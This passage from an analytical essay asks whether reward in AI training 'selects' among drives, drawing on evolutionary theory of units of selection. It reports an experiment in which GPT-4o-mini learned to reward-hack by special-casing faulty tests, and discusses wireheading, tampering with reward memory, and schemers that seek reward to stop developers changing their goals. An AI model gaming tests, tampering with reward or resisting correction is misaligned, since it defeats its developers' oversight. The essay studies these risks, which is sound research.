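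Azarbal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and a set of coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass all the tests, the model had to special-case its solution, like the assistant that makes its function accept 30 February. First, they generated solutions with an extra instruction that the model must pass the tests, even by special-casing, to be rewarded. With this instruction, the model hacked 28 percent of the time. Second, they removed the hacks. They drew ten samples for each problem, selected honest solutions and filtered these again with a language model as judge. Azarbal also checked many solutions by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples. Third, they fine-tuned the model on these examples with the extra instruction deleted from the prompt, which the post calls re-contextualization. For comparison, they also trained a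 model on the same examples with the instruction left in.

They then tested both models on new problems of the same kind. The model trained without the instruction hacked significantly more than the original GPT-4o-mini, although it had trained only on honest solutions. The model trained with the instruction hacked less than it had before training.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest solutions. A judge model found that half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent identified a test as wrong. In one text, the model solving the problem wrote that its function would need special cases to pass tests that seemed to conflict with ordinary date rules, then implemented the function correctly. Most texts were milder. Azarbal classed two of ten randomly chosen texts as suspicious, one as borderline and seven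 as innocent.

Subliminal learning is another possible explanation, but it does not explain the results alone. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that another copy of it wrote, even though the text seems unrelated to the trait. This should work mainly between copies of the same model, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. After training without the instruction, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less. But every model hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it.

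The factor $1-p$ helps to explain why the effect has different signs. Given an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o-mini would probably have written an honest solution anyway, so rewarding one changes the model little. Reasoning about how to satisfy a wrong test is less likely, so rewarding it causes a bigger update. For a model that usually hacks, the honest solution is the less likely one. A commenter under the post proposed a similar explanation, that this kind of reasoning was less likely for the model than this kind of answer.

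Turner, who mentored the project, sees the result as support for the idea that reward reinforces previous computations. In the discussion under the post, another commenter objects that this conflates two claims, that what a model writes in its reasoning affects how it generalises and that the internal cause of what it writes does. The experiment tests the first claim, but the second could still be false, because the gradient favours whatever change most easily makes the same text more likely, and that change could involve a different computation from the one that produced the text.

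The design of the experiment supports the objection. GPT-4o-mini wrote about passing the tests partly because it had been instructed to pass them, and the fine-tuning prompt no longer contained that instruction. The update therefore had to make this reasoning more likely in some other way, perhaps by strengthening a general tendency to worry about tests. When the team kept the instruction in the prompt, hacking went down. The result is good evidence that rewarding correct answers can strengthen unwanted tendencies, but it is weak evidence for P2 because the tendency that grew was probably not the one that had produced the text.

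The method was also supervised fine-tuning on selected examples, not reinforcement learning. The two have the same formula when every reward is 1, but in ordinary reinforcement learning the model trains on the same prompt it answered. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. In the multiple-choice version, the model picked between an honest and a special-cased solution, so no judge was needed. They agree with commenters that training on the solutions with the reasoning removed would be very informative. If hacking still rose, the written reasoning could not be the whole cause.

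### Wireheading

Wireheading is when an agent takes control of its own reward signal, as the trash robot would if it seized the button. Critics think Turner's argument understates this risk because he considers how an update changes the present agent but ignores what the training process is searching for. The agent, its sensors and the machine that stores its reward are parts of the same world, so the agent could bypass the reward program and write a large number into the memory where the score is kept. This is among the behaviors that earn the most reward, and a powerful enough training algorithm should find it, whatever the agent was thinking about beforehand.

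Turner's defenders reply that a training algorithm can only give credit for behaviour that occurs. An update will make reward tampering more likely only after the agent has tried it. Turner makes the same point about the theorems which guarantee that certain algorithms reach the behaviour with the highest reward. If these theorems applied to real agents, an agent would travel across the world for cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough. Turner thinks they don't apply, because they assume the agent tries every action, and a real agent that did so would soon kill itself.

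The defenders are right about the mechanics of policy gradient methods, since an action the agent never takes contributes nothing to the update. How reassuring this is depends on how rare the action is. If the coding assistant special-cases a test once in 10,000 attempts, a training run with a million attempts will contain about a hundred cases, and because $1-p$ is close to 1, each one that scores above average will cause a large update. Turner recommends keeping the button away from an AI until the AI understands what pressing it would do. That is practical for a physical button, but the assistant can reach a faulty test from the first day of training. Critics could also answer that a training algorithm need not make small changes to the current agent. One that modelled the world and planned its own experiments might discover tampering much sooner.

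Turner also argues that a robot that does understand the button would leave it alone if it cares about putting trash away. It can predict that pressing the button would change what it cares about, and that less trash would then end up in the can. Udell similarly argues that most people avoid heroin, despite knowing how strongly it would act on their reward circuitry, because their other values would be poorly served afterwards. Neither side disputes that this protection can fail when people misjudge the consequences, as addiction shows.

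The argument is less reassuring about scheming than about wireheading. An agent that avoids the button to preserve its values also has a reason to resist other changes to them, including those its developers intend. Pope, quoted in Turner's essay, says the AI would probably want to control the button to protect its values, which he classes as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. Carlsmith describes a schemer with the same motive, which seeks a high score so that training will not change its goals.

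### Broad training and agents that plan

Another objection accepts that updates act on what is already there, but holds that broad training will eventually favour thoughts about reward. An agent trained on one task can do well by pursuing something that correlates with reward on that task. With more tasks, fewer things correlate with reward on all of them, so an agent that pursues reward directly has the advantage.

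*Reward is not the optimization target* allows that this could happen. If a network is trained on both mazes and sonnets, a thought about reward could be active in both, whereas a computation about walls would be active only in mazes. In the model with $w_i$ and $a_i$, suppose that each of a hundred tasks has its own computation and that one computation about the score is equally active on all of them. After one rewarded attempt at each task, with a small learning rate, the shared weight has grown about a hundred times as much as any of the others. But a computation about what the user wants would also be active on every task, and would grow just as much. Training on many tasks favours general computations over narrow ones, and H and G are both general. For training to favour one of them over the other, they must lead to different answers on some tasks, or one must happen to be more active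 in the network.

Some evidence suggests that models think about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found that, over a run of reinforcement learning, o3's behaviour came to depend more on beliefs about grading. In a review published with Turner's essay, Olli Järviniemi says that various forms of reward-seeking behaviour are very likely, and gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking of unit tests as a real example. He considers this compatible with Turner's main point that reward-seeking does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning and needs a separate argument.

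In September 2023 Turner added that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, in which the agent learns how to act without a separate component that predicts the results of its actions. A model-based agent has such a component. If it predicts the reward from each plan and carries out the plan with the highest prediction, it seeks reward by design, and training does not first have to strengthen any thought about reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, is an extreme case, and Turner agrees that it would wirehead.

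Even here, whether the agent favors tampering with its reward memory depends on what the designers have it predict. If it ranks plans by the number it predicts the memory will contain, tampering ranks very high. If it instead uses its model of the world to predict how much trash will be in the can, and ranks plans by that, tampering gains it nothing, because changing the number in memory doesn't change the amount of trash in the can.

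## What biologists mean by a unit of selection

The word "selects" in P3, the premise that reward selects among drives, comes from evolutionary biology. Biologists and philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms, groups or something else. They call whatever it acts on the unit of selection, but they have used this phrase to mean several different things, and many of their disputes come from that confusion.

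### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual starting point is a review by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions on a population:

1. Variation: its members differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differences in fitness: members of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heritability: parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more.

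A population will evolve as long as its members vary, the variation affects how much they reproduce, and they pass on their fitness. These conditions aren't specific to genes or organisms, so they could apply to anything that meets them, and the inheritance could be cultural.

Lewontin's simplest case is a test-tube experiment by Spiegelman and colleagues, in which an enzyme copied RNA molecules and occasionally made mistakes. With a substance present that interferes with copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. If the two started in equal numbers, the mutant would make up about 81 percent of the RNA after 8.2 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant's share would have stayed at 50 percent.

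These molecules could evolve because each served as a template for more of its own kind. In the account of life's origin that Lewontin follows, the first complex molecules formed from simpler ones without a template. Some kinds may have formed faster and become common, but Lewontin holds that natural selection could not act on them because they did not reproduce.

Selection does not require competition for something scarce. Suppose two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, one dividing every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After an hour the first strain has multiplied by eight and the second by four. If they started in equal numbers, the first now makes up two thirds of the total, although neither has slowed the other down.

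In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls Lewontin's summary perhaps the most commonly cited one, and offers two new formulations. A more exact formulation would be useful partly because the effects of selection and inheritance can cancel out. Suppose half the plants in a field are 10 centimetres tall and leave two offspring each, while the other half are 12 centimetres tall and leave three. If every plant grows 0.2 centimetres shorter than its parent, the average height stays at 11 centimetres, even though the taller plants have more offspring and those offspring are taller than the shorter plants' offspring.

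### Replicators, vehicles and interactors

In a herd of deer, faster deer escape predators more often and leave more offspring, which also tend to be fast. One could say that selection acts on the deer, or on the genes that make them fast. Richard Dawkins introduced two terms to separate these answers. A replicator is anything that gets copied, and a gene is the standard example. A vehicle is a fairly discrete thing that houses replicators and helps preserve and spread them, as a deer does for its genes. Dawkins argued that the debate about units of selection should be about replicators.

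The philosopher David Hull replaced the term "vehicle" with "interactor". An interactor interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. This definition drops the idea that an organism exists to carry its genes. It also allows a gene to be both an interactor and a replicator, if it affects its own copying directly.

Elisabeth Lloyd later argued that two terms were still too few. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), she separates four questions that people have asked under the same name. For the deer, they are:

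- Interactor: what meets the environment as a whole, so that some replicators spread more than others? Here it is the individual deer.
- Replicator: what passes on its structure through copying? The genes do.
- Beneficiary: what gains in the long run from evolution by selection? Dawkins's answer is again the genes, because lines of copies can last for thousands of generations while each deer soon dies.
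- Manifestor of adaptation: what comes to have adaptations as a result? The deer does, if selection has gradually built longer legs or a better heart.

The answer to the last question depends on what counts as an adaptation. When soot darkened the trees in industrial England, dark peppered moths became more common. Dark colouring is an adaptation if that means any trait that spread through selection, but not if it means a new trait produced by selection, because the population already contained dark moths. Darwin's finches, by contrast, evolved beaks outside the range of their ancestors' beaks through many rounds of selection. Lloyd thinks biologists often find an interactor at some level, such as the group, and wrongly assume that it must also have adaptations of this second kind.

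When particular variants of neighbouring genes usually pass to offspring together, the replicator may be a long stretch of chromosome rather than a single gene. James Griesemer has proposed a broader category, the reproducer, which covers cases where parents pass on not only copied structure but also material and the capacity to develop.

Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, hold that interactors, not replicators, are the causal units of selection. A replicator can spread because of what the interactor carrying it does. Even with a complete record of which replicators spread, we would not know which interactors were responsible.

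### Selection of and selection for

Biologists can identify the interactor without knowing which of its traits affected its success. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, explains this problem with a child's toy. *From Toys to Games* describes the toy as having four platforms, each with narrower holes than the one above, and balls of various sizes and colours. When a child shakes it, the smallest balls fall to the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green and no others are, the toy sorts green balls from the rest, although colour has no effect on whether a ball fits through a hole.

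Sober would say that there is selection of green balls but selection for small size. "Selection of" describes which balls end up at the bottom, while "selection for" identifies the property that caused them to get there. One could check this by painting some of the small balls red and some of the large ones green. The small red balls would still fall through, and the large green ones would not. In biology, traits often change together because the same genes affect both, and Russell Lande's equation predicts how much selection for one trait will change the other.

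The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that natural selection can support this distinction. If every animal with one trait also has another, both spread or neither does, and he and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini concluded that selection cannot select for one and not the other. Sober (2008) answers with the example of a toy that sorts marbles by shape, used on marbles that are all both round and red. Fodor concedes that the toy selects for being round and not for being red. Sober thinks the same holds in nature, since the facts about a population include causal relations as well as which traits occur together. In a later reply, Sober adds that biologists already distinguish traits that evolve because of selection for them from traits that are merely correlated with those.

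This answer is convincing for size and colour, because they are different properties and a ball can have either without the other. It would not help with a ball's diameter and circumference, because neither can change without the other. Asking which of them the toy selects for is asking about one property under two names. Sober's distinction requires a real difference between the candidates, even if that difference hasn't yet shown up in the population.

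### The sickle-cell allele

Sober and Lewontin argued in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982) that selection usually does not act on genes. Their main example was the gene for sickle cell anaemia, the same gene to which Egan compared a belief.

An allele is one version of a gene, and each person has two alleles of the gene involved in sickle-cell anaemia, one from each parent. People with two copies of the ordinary allele, A, are vulnerable to malaria. People with one A and one sickle-cell allele, S, have some protection and are mostly healthy, but people with two copies of S have severe anaemia. In a region with malaria, the relative fitnesses might be 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS.

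Let $q$ be the proportion of S among all the alleles in the population. If people mate at random, a copy of S has another S as its partner with probability $q$ and an A with probability $1-q$. The average fitnesses of the two alleles are then

$$w_S = 0.2\,q + 1\,(1-q), \qquad w_A = 1\,q + 0.9\,(1-q)$$

and the proportion of S in the next generation is

$$q' = \frac{q\,w_S}{q\,w_S + (1-q)\,w_A}$$

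| Proportion of S | Fitness of S | Fitness of A | S in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.960 | 0.905 | 5.3% |
| 11.1% | 0.911 | 0.911 | 11.1% |
| 30% | 0.760 | 0.930 | 25.9% |

S spreads when it is rare, because almost every copy is paired with an A, and declines when it is common, because many copies are paired with another S. The two alleles have equal fitness when $q = 1/9$, or about 11 percent, and the population settles there. The disease, the malaria and the fitness of each genotype (each pair of alleles) are the same in all three rows, and only the proportion of S copies paired with an A rather than another S changes.

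At the equilibrium, the children of AA, AS and SS parents all have the same average fitness, 0.911. Lewontin's third condition therefore fails, as he pointed out in 1970 for cases of this kind. People with two copies of S still die early in every generation, so selection continues, but the population no longer evolves.

Sober and Lewontin accept that the allele fitnesses predict these changes correctly, but deny that they describe what causes them. The cause is the difference in health between people with different genotypes, and the fitnesses of S and A are averages over those people. Other critics of the gene-level view make the same complaint when they call it mere bookkeeping. We could likewise give each colour in Sober's toy a fitness, 1 for green and 0 for every other colour, and predict perfectly which colours reach the bottom.

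In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober proposed a test for when a factor counts as a cause across a population. The factor must raise the chance of the effect in at least one background and must not lower it in any. S fails this test because replacing A with S raises fitness from 0.9 to 1 when the partner is A but lowers it from 1 to 0.2 when the partner is S.

Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher replied in *The Return of the Gene* (1988) that an allele's partner is part of its environment. Selection favours S when the partner is A, and A when the partner is S. The allele has a definite causal effect in each environment, and its average effect changes with $q$ only because the mix of environments does. The effects of an organism's traits also depend on its surroundings. Dark colouring hides a moth on a sooty tree and exposes it on a pale one, but it affects the moth's survival in both places.

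Sterelny and Kitcher also concluded, more radically, that biologists can describe the same selection process in terms of genes or of organisms, often equally well, and that there is no further fact about which of them is the real target. Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, argues against their denial that selection has targets, meaning interactors, and against their claim to have independent gene-level causal accounts of every selection process.

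The sickle-cell case suggests that both sides are partly right. Sterelny and Kitcher show that an allele can be a cause relative to its genetic environment. Their argument doesn't apply to the toy's colours, because being green makes no difference to a ball in any surroundings. But the figures for each environment are just the genotype fitnesses under new names, and researchers had to measure the health of whole people to get them. The figures also don't give S a fitness of its own. The claim "selection favours S" is incomplete until we say what S is paired with and how often, because it is true when S is at a frequency of 5 percent and false at 30 percent.

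### Levels and degrees

The gene's-eye view leaves open the level at which selection acts. Samir Okasha's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2009) explains that selection at many levels, from cells to groups, can look the same from a gene's point of view, since all of it changes which genes become common. Lewontin describes a red mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which selection acts in opposite directions at two levels. Mutant particles outreproduce normal ones within a cell, but a fungus that contains only mutant particles dies. An observer could not tell from the resulting proportion of mutants alone that two processes had produced it.

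Selection at one level can also look like selection at another. A herd of fast deer may survive longer than a herd of slow ones because each fast deer is more likely to escape. A herd's average speed would then correlate with its survival, even though the herd as a whole did nothing to help its members. Okasha calls this a cross-level by-product in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006). Evidence of real selection among herds would have to show that something about the group affected its survival beyond the speed of its members. Lewontin wrote in 1970 that direct evidence of selection above or below the individual was almost completely missing. Lloyd reports that laboratory, field and breeding experiments have since shown that selection among groups can be very effective.

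The levels at which selection acts arose over time. Okasha describes the major evolutionary transitions, in which units that once lived and reproduced alone became parts of larger units, as when single cells evolved into multicellular organisms. Multicellular organisms had to become units of selection, and this could happen gradually.

Godfrey-Smith made room for such cases in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He defines a Darwinian population as a collection of things that can evolve by natural selection, and a Darwinian individual as any member of one. Burian notes in a review of the book that this puts populations before individuals. We first ask whether a collection can evolve by natural selection, and only then call its members units.

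According to the review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Godfrey-Smith arranges Darwinian processes on a spectrum from paradigm cases to marginal ones. He scores populations on several properties, including how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits, how much variation there is, and how far differences in reproduction depend on the members' own characteristics. For example, if lightning kills half the trees in a wood at random, the survivors leave more offspring, but not because of their own characteristics. He also considers whether similar organisms have similar fitness. If tiny changes in an organism changed its fitness unpredictably, selection could hardly build a complex organ through small improvements.

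Another of these properties is reproductive competition, the extent to which one member's success reduces another's. Lewontin treats competition as optional, while Godfrey-Smith treats it as a core feature of paradigm cases. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith on this point but argues that competition is not enough, and adds a requirement based on Alan Templeton's notion of exchangeability. The two strains of bacteria in plentiful broth satisfy Lewontin's conditions but are further from the paradigm than two strains in a crowded dish, where every cell of one takes up room that the other could have used.

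Cells in an animal's body show why a graded answer is useful. They divide, differ slightly and pass on their differences, and Lewontin counts both tissue repair and tumour growth as natural selection among cells. But the cells descend from one fertilised egg, so they start out almost identical, and most leave no descendants that outlive the animal. The cells of a healthy liver are therefore a marginal Darwinian population. A tumour whose cells mutate quickly and crowd out their neighbours is much closer to a paradigm one, although its lineages also usually end when the animal dies.

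## Whether drives in a network meet the conditions for selection

If reward selects among drives, as assumed in P3, there must be a population that meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, differences in fitness and heritability. Training involves three candidate populations.

| Population | What varies | What counts as success | How success carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the model samples | The text of each answer | A high reward | The update makes similar answers more probable |
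| Whole models | The weights, and so the behaviour | Developers release the model or build on it | Developers copy the weights |
| Drives inside one network | What each drive aims at | More influence over the answers | The drive is still in the weights after the update |

### Answers in a batch

During reinforcement learning, the coding assistant writes many answers to the same prompt. On the task with the faulty date test, special cases receive a reward of 1 and honest repairs receive 0. After the update, special cases are more common in the next batch. The answers clearly vary and differ in success, but it is less clear whether they inherit anything from one another.

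*Learning and Selection* (2008), a philosophy paper on whether learning is a selection process, gives three conditions that must hold if B is a copy or descendant of A. A and B must share some properties, A must cause B to come into existence, and B must have some of the shared properties because A had them. According to the paper, operant conditioning may well qualify as selection. A pigeon that gets food by pecking a button pecks it more and more often, so button-pecking multiplies while the pigeon's other behaviours become less frequent.

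The assistant's answers meet these conditions only loosely. The training program generates a fixed number of answers, so the contents of one batch don't affect the size of the next. Removing one rewarded special case would make later special cases slightly less probable, but no particular later answer descends from it alone. An answer that scores below average can also make similar answers less probable, whereas a deer that fails to breed just leaves no fawns.

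The arithmetic differs from copying too. Let $p$ be the probability of a special case, and suppose that a single adjustable number controls the choice, as in the earlier calculations. For a small learning rate, the expected policy gradient step changes $p$ by about

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Dividing by $p$ gives the growth relative to the current share, which is $0.081\eta$ when $p$ is 0.1 but only $0.0098\eta$ when $p$ is 0.01. If answers copied themselves in proportion to their reward, relative growth would be proportional to $1-p$, so a rare answer would spread slightly faster than a common one. Spiegelman's resistant RNA doubled every two minutes, no matter how rare it was.

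Sampled answers are therefore a marginal case. They resemble a paradigm Darwinian population in some ways, since an answer's score depends on its own content, and one answer can become more probable only if others become less so. But this would be selection among answers rather than drives, and the same special case could come from G or from a shortcut that doesn't involve thinking about a grader. *Physics of RL*, a toy model of how reward-seeking might emerge, gets closer to drives by sorting answers according to whether the model reasoned about reward, but it still describes the spread of a kind of answer.

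### Models that developers keep

Whole models meet Lewontin's conditions more easily than drives within a network do. Developers train many versions, discard most of them, and copy the weights of the rest exactly. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition between AI companies will satisfy the conditions, and that natural selection will then produce selfish AIs that seek dominance.

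Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development can satisfy the conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also satisfy them, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. They place AI development far from the paradigm case on Godfrey-Smith's spectrum. Engineers can partly foresee what a change will do, they sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and they borrow ideas from rival systems, which mixes the lines of descent. Most importantly, people control which systems reproduce. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich call this kind of control domestication, and it doesn't guarantee safety, since an army could select the most lethal systems. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be dangerous if they copied themselves and competed for resources without supervision.

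Developers can also select against drives that reward favours. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward for its own sake will accept and reveal its motive, while a schemer that wants to reach deployment has a reason to refuse. These tests could remove the first kind of training-gamer and leave the second, more dangerous kind, even though training rewarded both alike.

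Of the three populations, whole models are the most plausible candidates for selection, but selection among them doesn't support P3. Developers keep or discard a network as a whole, so if it contains both H and G, both survive or both disappear. Choosing among models can favour those in which G is weak, but it can't strengthen H relative to G inside any one of them.

### Drives inside one network

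To say that a drive succeeds, we need some measure of its success. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses influence, meaning how far a cognitive pattern is counterfactually responsible for what the model does. As an illustration, it suggests removing the pattern, perhaps by setting some weights to zero, and measuring how much the model's choices change. For a drive $d$ and an input $x$, this gives

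$$I(d; x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{-d}(\cdot|x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\big)$$

where $\pi_{-d}$ is the model without the drive. The KL divergence is 0 if the removal changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. A pattern "is selected" if its influence increases.

This definition doesn't mention reproduction, and it's hard to see where reproduction would come in. A gradient step edits one network and copies nothing. If the network had one G before the step, it has one G afterwards, possibly with more influence. The later G resembles the earlier one and exists because of it, but a person's heart on Tuesday is related to their heart on Monday in the same way. *Learning and Selection* states that its three conditions are not enough to make something a copy. It also describes rocks on a beach, where waves grind the soft ones to sand first. This sorts the rocks, but it isn't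 selection in the paper's sense because hard rocks don't produce new hard rocks.

Unlike rocks, drives can grow in influence. In this way they resemble empires, one of the marginal cases Boudry and Friederich list. Empires expand at different rates but don't clearly reproduce.

A gradient step can also change what a drive does. A predator that catches a slow deer changes the proportion of slow deer in the herd, but it doesn't change the other deer. Suppose the assistant acts from H and keeps losing reward for refusing to accept 30 February. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that training might make such a model believe that the developers want it to special-case tests, rather than make it want to special-case them itself. The assistant would then write the special case because of H. An observer who counted special cases would conclude that G had replaced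 H, although only a belief had changed. Developers could tell the difference by convincing the assistant that they don't want special cases. The assistant with the changed belief should stop, while one driven by G should continue for as long as special cases score well.

Lewontin's conditions require parents and offspring, so drives inside one network fail them. If growth can substitute for reproduction, drives are at best a marginal case. This doesn't refute P3, since a gardener can favour one rose bush over another by watering it more, although neither reproduces. This works because the gardener can water each bush separately, so P3 still needs a reason to think that each drive gets its own reward.

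### The dispute over the evolution analogy

Several papers argue for a close mathematical link between evolution and gradient training. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2021) studied networks that learn through random changes to their weights, with a rule that accepts or rejects each change according to its effect on the loss. It showed that this process is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise in the limit of very small changes.

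Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that the acceptance rule comes from statistical physics, and derives gradient methods from population genetics instead. The derivation starts from a large population that reproduces asexually and follows small groups within it. Ordinary gradient descent becomes a valid simulation of such a group if one adds noise of a particular kind. To a first approximation, the noise in generation $g$ must have the covariance

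$$W_g = \mu^2 I - (V_{g+1} - V_g)$$

where $\mu$ is the typical size of a mutation, $I$ is the identity matrix and $V_g$ describes how spread out the group is. If the spread stays constant, the noise is simply that of the mutations. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, fits only after a change to the way it carries momentum from one step to the next.

Developers don't add this noise in ordinary training. The noise there comes from estimating the gradient on a small batch of examples, so two weights that respond to the same examples will be pushed up or down together, even if the average push on each is zero. Grimmer's mutations, by contrast, are independent from one weight to the next.

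Even if we set that aside, the equivalence concerns the wrong population for P3. Each member of Grimmer's population has a complete genotype, which for a neural network means a full set of weights. H and G would be traits of these imagined networks, much as speed is a trait of deer. The mathematics may justify saying that training resembles evolution among possible networks, but it doesn't show that the actual network contains a population of drives.

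A separate dispute is about what we can infer about AI from evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) rejects the argument that AI capabilities will leap ahead suddenly because human capabilities did. The animals of one generation collectively perform billions of steps of learning, but almost all of what they learn is lost when they die, and differences in reproduction then shift the next generation's traits slightly. A network keeps what it learned in earlier training steps, so it has no comparable loss to overcome.

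*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that explaining one episode in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether, because the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* also defends the comparison, listing parallels between evolution and AI training. For example, training a model to withstand adversarial inputs usually makes it worse overall, just as antibiotic-resistant bacteria lose out to ordinary ones when there is no antibiotic. It marks some of its other parallels as tenuous.

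The reply is correct that an imperfect analogy can still suggest hypotheses. But the parallel about robustness concerns how whole systems respond to pressure, and it would hold whether or not a network contained separate drives. Pope's point is more relevant to P3 because it concerns what a process preserves from one step to the next.

### What accompanies reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner uses the evolution analogy to argue against the idea that training must produce reward-seekers. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives, but humans don't spend their lives trying to maximise it. Turner concludes that even if a process selects for something, we can't infer that its products will pursue it.

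The essay also gives a more direct argument. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the environment. Selecting for reward then also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. In general, it selects equally strongly for every condition that is both necessary and sufficient for reward, so an agent that pursues reward would have no advantage over one that pursues the goal.

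Under Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*, "selects for" is too strong here. If we painted the goal blue, the agent would still get reward for reaching it, so there was selection *of* reaching red objects but not selection *for* it. The same test is less useful for separating drives. While the goal is red, a drive to reach red objects takes the agent to the goal, so it causes reward as effectively as a drive to reach the goal would. Turner's conclusion still holds, because the two drives earn the same reward until some task separates them.

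Varied training creates more of these tasks. Suppose there are 1,000 things an agent could pursue instead of reward, and each has an independent 0.9 probability of leading to full reward in any given environment. After 50 environments, about five of the 1,000 will have worked every time, since $0.9^{50}$ is about 0.005. Pursuing reward works in all 50 if the agent is competent and can tell what earns it.

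*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a case in which reinforcement might favour general motivations, such as seeking reward or scheming. This could happen when a model is trained in a new environment where it has no specialised habit that scores well but can work out which behaviour would.

But the calculation counts only agents that pursue the same thing in every environment. An agent could pursue a different thing in each one, which the post calls a kludge, and still earn full reward in all 50. This is somewhat plausible because developers might use only a handful of reward functions, and the agent would need only one motivation for each.

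More varied tasks can count against an assistant that only wants to help, if the graders are sometimes wrong, but they don't help us predict which of the remaining motivations training will produce. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) notes that reward-seekers, schemers and well-tuned kludges would all behave the same way in training if each were optimal, since they would all do whatever earned the most reward.

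### Reward that depends on a combination

So far each drive has earned its reward separately, but two parts of a network will often earn it together. Suppose the assistant's reward on a set of coding problems depends on both its task skill (its ability to write good code) and its reward reasoning (working out what the grader will check).

| | No reward reasoning | Reward reasoning |
|---|---|---|
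| No task skill | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Task skill | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Reward reasoning adds 0.3 when the assistant has skill and nothing when it doesn't, because reasoning about what the grader rewards doesn't help an assistant that can't write the code. Skill adds 0.5 without reward reasoning and 0.8 with it.

These figures don't determine how to divide the reward between skill and reward reasoning. The assistant with both earns 0.8 more than the assistant with neither. If we credit each part with what the full assistant would lose without it, skill gets 0.8 and reward reasoning gets 0.3, which add up to too much. Crediting each with what it would add by itself gives 0.5 and 0, which add up to too little. We could instead use the Shapley value, which averages what each part adds over the two orders in which the parts might be added. Skill then gets 0.65 and reward reasoning 0.15. These add up to 0.8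 only because the Shapley value is defined so that the credits equal the total.

The sickle-cell allele had a similar problem, since its fitness depended on which allele it was paired with. Reward reasoning is easier to defend as a cause. It raises reward in one setting and never lowers it, so it passes the test that Sober used against the allele. It can cause reward even if no share of the reward can be attributed to it alone.

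The best defence of P3 is that gradient descent never needs the shares. Let $s$ be the probability that the assistant uses its skill on a problem and $g$ the probability that it reasons about reward, and suppose the two are independent. The expected reward is

$$J = 0.1 + 0.5\,s + 0.3\,s g$$

and the marginal contributions are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial g} = 0.3\,s, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial s} = 0.5 + 0.3\,g$$

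Both are definite numbers for any network. A slight increase in reward reasoning has a value of $0.03$ per unit when $s$ is 0.1 and $0.27$ when $s$ is 0.9. This value changes during training, but each gradient step uses only the current one.

This is a good defence of a more modest premise, that reward favours more reward reasoning in this network at this point in its training. It doesn't show that training strengthens whichever drive earns the most. Suppose a separate adjustable number controls each probability through the function $\sigma$ used earlier. With $s = 0.99$ and $g = 0.1$, the expected step moves the number for reward reasoning by about $0.027\eta$ and the number for skill by about $0.005\eta$. The number for reward reasoning moves more, even though skill produces most of the reward, because the assistant already uses its skill almost every time.

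We can also add up the marginal contributions over a whole training run, but the total depends on the route $s$ and $g$ take. If $s$ rises from 0 to 1 before $g$ does, reward reasoning gets credit for 0.3 of the improvement. If $g$ rises first, reward reasoning gets none, and if they rise together at the same rate, it gets 0.15. An actual run takes only one route, so its total is well defined, but the total isn't a fixed property of reward reasoning and can differ between runs.

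The derivative with respect to $g$ also assumes that skill stays the same while reward reasoning increases, which may not be true if both use the same weights.

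## How shared parameters link one drive to another

When two dispositions depend on the same weights, a training step that changes one will usually change the other as well. P4, the premise that strengthening one drive leaves its rivals unchanged or weaker, is a claim about the direction of that side effect. For a small step, we can calculate this direction from the gradients of the two dispositions.

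### The coupling matrix

The two measurements from the intervention criterion are $b_G$, for satisfying the formatting check, and $b_H$, for fixing bugs that no test covers. Their log-odds, $\log\frac{b}{1-b}$, are $s_G$ and $s_H$. Log-odds are 0 for something the assistant does half the time, and they have no upper limit.

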